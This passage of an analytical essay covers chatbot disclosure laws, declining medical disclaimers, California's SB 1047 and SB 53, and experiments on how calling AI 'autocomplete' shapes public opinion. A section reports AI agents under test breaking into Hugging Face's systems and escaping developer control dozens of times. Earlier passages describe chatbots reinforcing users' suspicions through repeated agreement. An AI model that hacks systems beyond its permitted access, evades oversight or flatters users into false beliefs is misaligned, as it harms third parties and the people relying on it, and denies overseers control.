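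Dohnány and colleagues attribute the harm to a feedback loop between a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and a person's cognitive biases over a long series of conversations. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user who suspects that their coworkers are plotting against them, then agree again when the user returns with more evidence. The user trusts the chatbot more and talks to other people less, so nobody contradicts the suspicion. This could happen even if the user always knew they were typing to software. If this is how the worst cases develop, a chatbot that disagreed at the right moment would help more than one that regularly announced that it was not human.

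The ELIZA effect also suggests that reminders may not stop users from treating a chatbot like a person, since people can respond socially to a program they know is simple. A contributor to the Oxford Uehiro blog doubts that the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to prevent this, and suspects that even a better-designed intervention might fail. But these are arguments about how people are likely to react, and a reminder could still help some users a little.

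Telling people that a chatbot is not human also gives them no reason to doubt its advice. People can rely on a machine because it is a machine, as they do when they trust a calculator over their own arithmetic. To have reason to doubt a wrong answer about a drug, a patient needs to know how often the model gets such questions wrong.

A good test of the reminder would randomly assign users to different schedules and wordings, follow them for months, and measure dependence, loneliness and how often they acted on bad advice. It would also need enough isolated people to study them separately. If a reminder slightly helped 99 users in 100 and badly hurt the other one, a trial of 500 people would include about five who were hurt, and the average result could easily fail to show it.

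From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to tell its Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The statute limits the reports to those subjects, so they won't show whether anyone left a conversation, or felt worse, after a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

### The medical disclaimers that disappeared

Models used to give more warnings unprompted. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five developers 500 medical questions, three times each, in early 2025. The questions came from common internet searches, and a doctor had reviewed them. The researchers counted the answers that contained an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

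| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is large, but the 2022 figure is uncertain because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement about the model's qualifications. They tested the models through the developer interface, so people using the ordinary apps may have seen different warnings.

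Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers far more often on some topics than others. They appeared in 81% of its answers about mental health, 14% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

The same researchers gave the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but their separate figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for nearly all of that average, with disclaimers on 69% of its X-ray answers.

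Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because an accurate model still makes mistakes, and people may be less prepared for them. Developers might reply that warnings should become rarer as errors do. The study counted disclaimers but didn't test whether seeing one changed how patients behaved, so it can't settle that disagreement. It does show that developers can't be relied on to keep disclaimers voluntarily, which is a reason to require them by law if they work.

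### The case for a cheap and honest notice

A true reminder costs an operator very little. It may protect the minority of users who are confused, including young children, and a company unwilling to tell its customers that they are talking to software probably has a bad reason. A notice for everyone also works without an age check, which rules that apply only to minors would need in some form. Ambrose (2026) objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that forcing chatbots to collect more personal information is a backwards way to protect children.

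Reminders are also easier to defend under the First Amendment. US courts generally give governments more freedom to make a company state an undisputed fact about its product, such as that a chatbot is not human, than to restrict what people may say. A ban on flattery or on expressing opinions restricts the output itself, and would be harder to defend if courts decided that chatbot output is protected speech, a question Judge Conway did not settle in *Garcia*.

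Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, nevertheless tells policymakers not to rely on warning labels to educate users about harms. She also advises against stricter rules such as content restrictions, time limits and age checks for all users. She prefers parental controls, digital literacy and measures to address conversations about suicide.

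### Did reminders replace stronger duties?

A version of the underregulation argument applies to these laws. If legislators believe that users come to harm because they forget that a chatbot is software, they can order companies to remind users of this without requiring changes to the product itself.

California's first law provides some evidence for this. An earlier version, summarised in California Assembly's *SB 243*, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging users to use them more. The final statute dropped that duty. Legislators also cut back the earlier version's requirement to give every user a notice at the start and a reminder every three hours. If they had been trading design rules for reminders, they would have had reason to keep the reminders strong.

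Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2025 veto of AB 1064, a stronger bill on children and chatbots, fits the worry better. In a message reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, he pointed to SB 243, which he had just signed, and listed the reminders among its protections. The milder law evidently made the veto easier to explain. However, the reminders were only part of that law, and Newsom mentioned its crisis protocols first.

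The gap lasted less than a year. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. An earlier version had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to prepare safety plans and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Operators must also assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit. They have to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

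OpenAI supported the law. A duty to alert parents makes sense only if software can recognise that a child is in danger, so legislators plainly had not dismissed chatbots as too simple to do that.

New York also moved from requiring notices to regulating design. On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features for minors. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions. It also may not imply a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and companies can't use their terms of use to waive liability.

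This is still deflation, but instead of giving the child a notice to read, the statute requires the company to make the product behave less like a friend. It refers to the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", which treats the question of whether chatbots are sentient as settled, though philosophers still dispute it. But the statute doesn't imply that a non-sentient machine is weak. Most of the features it bans are dangerous because a chatbot can perform them well.

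The new law also closes the gap for general assistants by covering any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. It exempts a research or productivity tool only if the tool cannot respond on other topics, so marketing ChatGPT as office software would not exempt it.

If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is upset about failing a maths test, and it asks on Tuesday whether she feels better, the chatbot probably breaks two of the rules. One bans unprompted questions about emotions, and the other bans using personal matters the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. Asking the same question would be part of a teacher's job. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins"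 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The worry about weak remedies is therefore better supported for adults than for children. Legislators may have given adults fewer protections because they trust them to choose their own company, not because they think a notice makes the product safe. Either way, New York still allows a companion chatbot to flatter adults who have passed the age check and tell them it missed them, as long as the operator provides the crisis protocol and the reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

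## California's SB 1047 and the argument that models were too weak to regulate

States began to regulate companion chatbots after the chatbots had been linked to deaths, but SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, addressed harms that had not happened yet. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, which its opening findings linked to possible "future development" in AI. Anyone who thought language models were little more than autocomplete had an obvious reason to oppose the bill, and one of the field's most famous researchers came close to making that argument.

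### What the bill would have required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds roughly approximated ability, since nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists.

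The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

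Many of the duties would have begun before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, it would have had to run the tests, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

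If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages and a court order.

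### "Quite stupid" models and the intelligence of cats

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued against such laws before Wiener introduced his bill. Gizmodo reports that LeCun compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He said that the proposed rules were about existential risk, and that nobody yet had a system that could rival a cat's ability to learn. He called regulation at that stage "counterproductive".

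Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar argument to the BBC in July 2023, when Meta released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download. Critics feared that open release would put dangerous technology in the wrong hands. Clegg replied that their warnings were about models that didn't exist, and that the current ones were "quite stupid" in many ways.

LeCun was still arguing along these lines when SB 1047 reached the governor. VentureBeat reports that he publicly rebuked the bill's supporters a day after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, endorsed it. LeCun thought supporters who worked at AI companies were naive about how hard the next steps would be and overestimated how fast they could make progress.

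This argument combines a claim about current models with a forecast. The claim about current models may well have been right in 2023, but it was a weak objection to SB 1047. Fortune (2024) gave a model that OpenAI was still developing as an example of what the bill would cover. The bill also would have required developers to find out whether their models were dangerous, without presuming that any particular model was. A company whose model turned out to be harmless could have released it, but would still have had to pay for the tests and audits.

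The comparison with cats is also a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is. A language model needs an enormous amount of text to learn, while a cat learns about its surroundings from very little experience, but the model can still be much better at finding flaws in software.

The case for waiting depended mostly on the forecast of when dangerous models would arrive. If they were decades away, California could wait, and rules written in 2024 would probably have fitted the eventual technology badly. But waiting would leave little time to write a law, set up an agency and train auditors if dangerous models were only two years away.

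### Objections that did not depend on weak models

Most of the opposition to SB 1047 relied on other arguments. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose AI company had raised $230 million, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). People have more reason to worry about this if they expect a lot from AI than if they think it is a toy. Bengio (2024), who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, replied to Li that the bill was a "bare minimum" and that complying with it would take little work.

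The objection about open models was more specific. A developer that lets people download a model loses control of the copies. SB 1047 partly allowed for this, since it required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model didn't pose an unreasonable risk, and derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A company such as Meta could therefore have been held responsible for what strangers did with a model it could no longer recall. This worry grows as models become more capable, so it is hard to reconcile with Clegg's defence of open release.

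Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that only they could afford. LeCun agreed, and accused people who warned about AI of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Others wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of models, much as Wang and Barocas later argued about European law.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) contains almost nothing of LeCun's argument. He wrote that AI's capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace". His main objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

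Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This is the argument for regulating how models are used. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI's abilities were developing, and he didn't want to curtail innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom rejected the view that AI was too limited to need a law. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He came closest to playing AI down when he called it "a technology still in its infancy", a phrase he used to argue for adaptable rules.

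Opponents played down what the models could do, but the governor didn't rely on that argument in his veto message. The message was a politician's public explanation and may leave out what mattered most to him. Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening over the bill. LeCun's reputation may also have helped make opposition respectable. But if the governor privately thought the models were weak, he had no need to write that small ones might be dangerous, and writing it made it harder for him to veto the next bill.

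Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom's veto message had him faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's next actions suggest that he was more concerned about it going too far.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the most advanced models, and Wiener used their report to write a new bill. Newsom signed it as SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after the US Senate removed a moratorium that could have stopped California from enforcing it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models.

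| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models |
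| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, as well as damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom had objected in 2024 to deciding which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Brookings explains that SB 53 uses the same test and the same threshold. It also doesn't cover the smaller, specialised models he had warned about. The legislature did remove most of the burden on companies. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what other people do with their models. Under SB 1047, the developer of the smallest covered model could have faced a first penalty ten times as high as SB 53's maximum. The cost to the industry therefore explains the veto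 better than the threshold does, and much better than any belief that AI was weak.

SB 53 still has some force. According to Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, employees can sue if they face retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk, and companies must publicly describe how they manage such risks. But Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. One change required companies to report certain hacking incidents only if someone was physically hurt.

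### Doubters who wanted rules anyway

LeCun argued against regulating current AI because he thought it was too weak, but other sceptics didn't draw that conclusion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind language models, was "hitting a wall". A year later he told a Senate committee that the government should review AI systems for safety before companies deploy them widely, as it does with medicines, and that an agency should monitor them afterwards and be able to recall them. He also urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, though he thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Marcus sees the unreliability of AI systems as a reason to regulate them, because companies connect them to things that matter.

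In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that models are improving quickly in the laboratory. But they expect the effects on society to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use a new technology well, as factories did with electricity.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", would not have chosen SB 1047's approach. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive e-mail from a fraudster's, so they would put most of the defences in e-mail filters and recipients' habits, an approach they call resilience. They also want governments to collect evidence to reduce their uncertainty about AI, and they support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

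SB 53 contains all three of those measures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains why they also appeal to people who expect faster change. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Someone can support that requirement without deciding how capable models will become.

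People who doubted rapid progress were on both sides of the 2024 dispute. Marcus and LeCun had similar complaints about language models but opposite views of the bill, which suggests that their views of companies and governments influenced their politics more than their estimates of the technology did.

### What the break-in at Hugging Face shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. METR found in an August investigation that about 700 agents had taken part. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

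Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only 22 months before the break-in. The break-in is strong evidence against the forecast that legislators had plenty of time, though it doesn't refute what LeCun and Clegg said about the models of 2023. One of the dangers SB 1047 described was a model acting without supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and opponents who considered that danger remote were wrong about how soon it would happen.

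However, SB 1047 was about mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and nobody has reported anything close to that scale. The incident also provides little evidence about Li's worry over innovation or the objection about open models, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

It is also unclear how much SB 1047 would have helped. Its ban on running a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models at the time. The duties that began before training would still have applied if the models were large enough. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident if the attorney general could show that it made a critical harm more likely. But the company says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later, so a 72-hour deadline would have started after the attack was over.

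The bill would most plausibly have made a difference through its yearly audit, because an outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was poor. SB 53 doesn't require such an audit. Mission Local points out that outside researchers could study the incident only because OpenAI gave them access.

SB 53 didn't apply either. According to Pho, the state said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Regulating risky uses, as Newsom preferred, would also have missed the break-in, because it happened during a test that involved no customer or product. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models in training or evaluation. Wiener says the state should have kept his original bill.

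Lawmakers left stricter duties out of SB 53 because companies objected to them and the governor had already vetoed one bill that contained them. They do not seem to have left them out because they underestimated AI, since they took catastrophic risk seriously enough to define it in the statute.

### California's lawsuit

California had no specific law to use, so it turned to older ones. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the profits from the conduct and $2,500 for each violation.

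The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the accountability argument in nearly its pure form. It describes OpenAI's models as "complex software", objects to "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", and blames OpenAI for knowingly testing dangerous models in an environment with known types of weakness and too little oversight.

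Yet Bonta's lawyers also emphasize how capable the software is. They write that the models can find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They need this description as well because the state says the attack was foreseeable, which is true only because OpenAI knew how capable its models were. A company would have a stronger defense if it had sincerely believed it was testing autocomplete.

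OpenAI answers that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. If the case reaches judgment, the main dispute will probably be over what OpenAI knew before July and what precautions that knowledge required, and the claim that the models were weak would help neither side.

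## Surveys and experiments on how descriptions of AI change the public's view of risk

California's legislators could ask experts what language models can do, but most voters have to rely on their own use of chatbots and on what other people tell them. If voters hear that a model is just autocomplete, they may worry less about it and put less pressure on politicians to regulate it. Surveys measure what people believe about AI, but only an experiment that assigns descriptions at random can show whether a description changed anyone's mind.

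### What people think a chatbot does

In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what happens when they ask a tool like ChatGPT a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that the software guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

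Most people, then, don't already think of a chatbot as autocomplete, and the effect of describing it that way probably depends on what they believed before. Someone who thinks of it as a database expects it to contain the right answer, so learning that it predicts words is a reason to check what it writes. The same description may relieve someone who pictures a scheming digital mind. If an experiment includes both kinds of people, their reactions could cancel out in the average.

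A majority in the Searchlight poll also supported regulating AI, and 72% were wrong about how a chatbot works. If everyone answered both questions, more than a fifth of the sample must have supported regulation while misunderstanding how a chatbot works. People evidently don't need to understand next-token prediction to support regulation.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people choose their own descriptions of AI. In most months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable metaphors in total. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand. The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). One participant called AI "a computer predicting the next word", but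 such answers were too rare to form a group. The group closest to a parrot compared AI to a mirror that imitates people (4%).

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. Models improved greatly in those months, so the public's descriptions did not track performance very closely. People can evidently come to see a chatbot as more human-like without thinking it more competent.

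The metaphors were related to how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

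This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because people who already like AI will pick flattering comparisons. The scores are also crude. The remark about a computer predicting the next word was scored as warm, even though the person who wrote it added that the computer has no understanding. Measuring trust is also a poor substitute for asking about regulation, since many people trust their bank and still want it inspected.

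### "Artificial intelligence" or "statistical model"

Before ChatGPT existed, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing a system's name changes what people think of it, in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms and asked what the thing it named was like. Another 622 people read a short story about an employee. In one version, a system judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers, and in the other, it assigned him maintenance work in a factory. Within each version, the researchers changed only the term for the system, such as "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", or replaced the system with a human manager.

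| Term | Competence (1–5) | Trust to judge Chris's work (1–7) | Trust to assign his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | not asked | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People thought a statistical model less competent than an artificial intelligence, but they trusted it more to judge Chris, by 1.19 points. That is about one standard deviation, a large difference. They also thought it fairer, by about a point. People who worry about underregulation should expect this pattern, in which a duller name makes a controversial use of software seem more acceptable.

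For assigning maintenance work, people trusted the system least when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". I wouldn't put much weight on this result, though, because only about 40 people read each version, and "sophisticated" is an odd word to include in a deflating label. Calling the system a "computer program", which is closer to what people mean by "mere software", did not clearly change how much they trusted it in either story. The name also made no clear difference when Langer and colleagues asked whether the system could do 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather, better than a human.

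Langer and colleagues speculate that the EU's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" might have attracted less public attention if they had been called guidelines for "Trustworthy Computer Programs". In their study, people rated computer programs as competent as AI but much more familiar. If the title mattered, it may therefore have been because AI sounded new rather than because it sounded more capable.

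### Human-like and plain wording

Critics of hype often object to saying that software "knows" or "decides" because they think such verbs lead people to trust it too much. Emily Bender, who cowrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, helped test this idea in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invented 16 products and wrote two short pitches for each, one with human-like language and one without. They then showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described each way, and asked which they would trust more.

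When people chose products for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, which is close enough to half to be chance. The product mattered more. People preferred human-like pitches for personal assistants. For drones, they preferred plain pitches in the first of two studies, but that preference disappeared when the researchers changed the kind of human-like language in the drone pitches. Many participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils. One would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people, a reason unrelated to the wording of the pitches.

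A forced choice between two products can't show whether plain language makes people less worried about both. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that. Between January and May 2026, they asked Americans about AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages of articles to read. Some people read about language models and others about recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815.

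Using human-like verbs to describe AI made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, whether people expected it to replace doctors and teachers, and its overall effect on society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe, by contrast, clearly made people think worse of AI's effect on society and doubt that testing could make AI safe. The survey could therefore detect changes of opinion, and an article's content mattered more than whether it used human-like verbs.

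Hou and colleagues also asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI itself by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Readers of the plain version did not detectably blame developers more than other readers did, as they should have if calling a model mere software keeps responsibility on the company. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether the accountability argument holds for public opinion, and it counts against the argument, though courts can reason differently from survey respondents.

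About 170 people in the experiment by Hou and colleagues read each version of the articles on language models. With groups that size, a conventional test has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The plain version also played down the models only slightly. It removed the suggestion that they have minds, but it still described their "runaway success" and never implied that they can't do much. The experiment did not ask about support for regulation.

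### A five-minute lesson in next-word prediction

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a description closer to "autocomplete" in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without a background in computing to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines that "simply predict what word comes next", and showed how a model might finish the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". Another gave tips on using the models as tools. The third presented them as companions and said that talking to one is like talking to a close friend.

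Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine video did not detectably lower the ratings. Most people already thought language models have little emotional life, so there may have been little for the explanation to debunk.

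People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models, rating their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 among people who watched no video. The difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation. Viewers were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. An accurate account of next-word prediction seems to have made people slightly fonder of the technology, which fits Kelsey Piper's suspicion that the autocomplete description is popular because it is reassuring. But because the comparison group watched nothing, any clear, friendly lesson might have had the same effect. The machine video also said that language models are transforming society, so its viewers were unlikely to conclude that the models were trivial.

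In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. People answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that the authorities have banned all diving there.

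Participants agreed with Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. However, viewers of the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. This modestly supports the idea that people who think of a chatbot as a text predictor are better prepared for harm from error, though thinking this way helps only when the error is visible. Whether an answer was true had no reliable effect on how often participants accepted it, and most false answers outside an experiment don't contradict themselves.

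Meanwhile, people's average estimate of models' abilities in capacities such as thinking and remembering fell from 5.58 in 2024 to 5.22 in 2025, although the models had improved. Chen and colleagues screened the two samples differently, so the fall may not be real. If it is, growing familiarity may be enough to make people less impressed, even if nobody tells them that the software is autocomplete.

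### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that describing AI as powerful enough to destroy humanity distracts people from the harms it causes now. Such descriptions are the opposite of calling it "just autocomplete". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether messages about AI destroying humanity make ordinary readers worry less about present harms.

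Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about AI destroying humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes are and how serious they would be.

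Headlines about extinction made readers more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

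One result, however, could have been a real distraction effect. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The larger third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance.

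This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to individual readers' worries, at least straight after they read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction eight out of ten, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hanna and Bender were mainly complaining about regulators, so the result does not refute that part of their argument, which still has no measurements to support it.

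In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper openly aims to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. Most of their examples are harms that arise because AI is capable, so a campaigner who warned that AI will take people's jobs and then added that it is only autocomplete would give the audience a reason to doubt the warning.

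### Why this doesn't answer the question about deflation

Hoes and Gilardi's result that making AI sound more dangerous doesn't reduce concern about present harms doesn't imply that making it sound feebler won't either. A headline about extinction adds a worry without giving readers a reason to give up existing ones, such as deepfakes. The claim that AI is just autocomplete gives them such a reason, since it suggests that the software can't do some of the things they are worried about.

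Hoes and Gilardi's participants were already quite worried about immediate harms before they read anything, so concern also had more room to fall than to rise. None of the groups read that AI is weak, and even the headlines about its benefits presented it as capable.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to be told that language models are just autocomplete and then measured how much harm they expected or how much regulation they wanted. Existing studies each cover part of this. Langer and colleagues varied the label but measured trust and fairness. Chen and colleagues explained how language models work but asked about minds, feelings and reliance. Hou and colleagues asked about several risks, but they used plain wording that did not cast doubt on what the models could do.

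Descriptions sometimes change what people want governments to do. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to support rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast preying on the city leaned towards punishment. Calling language models "autocomplete" could plausibly affect opinion too, but people have firmer views about some subjects than others, and AI may differ from crime in this respect.

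### What polls can and can't add

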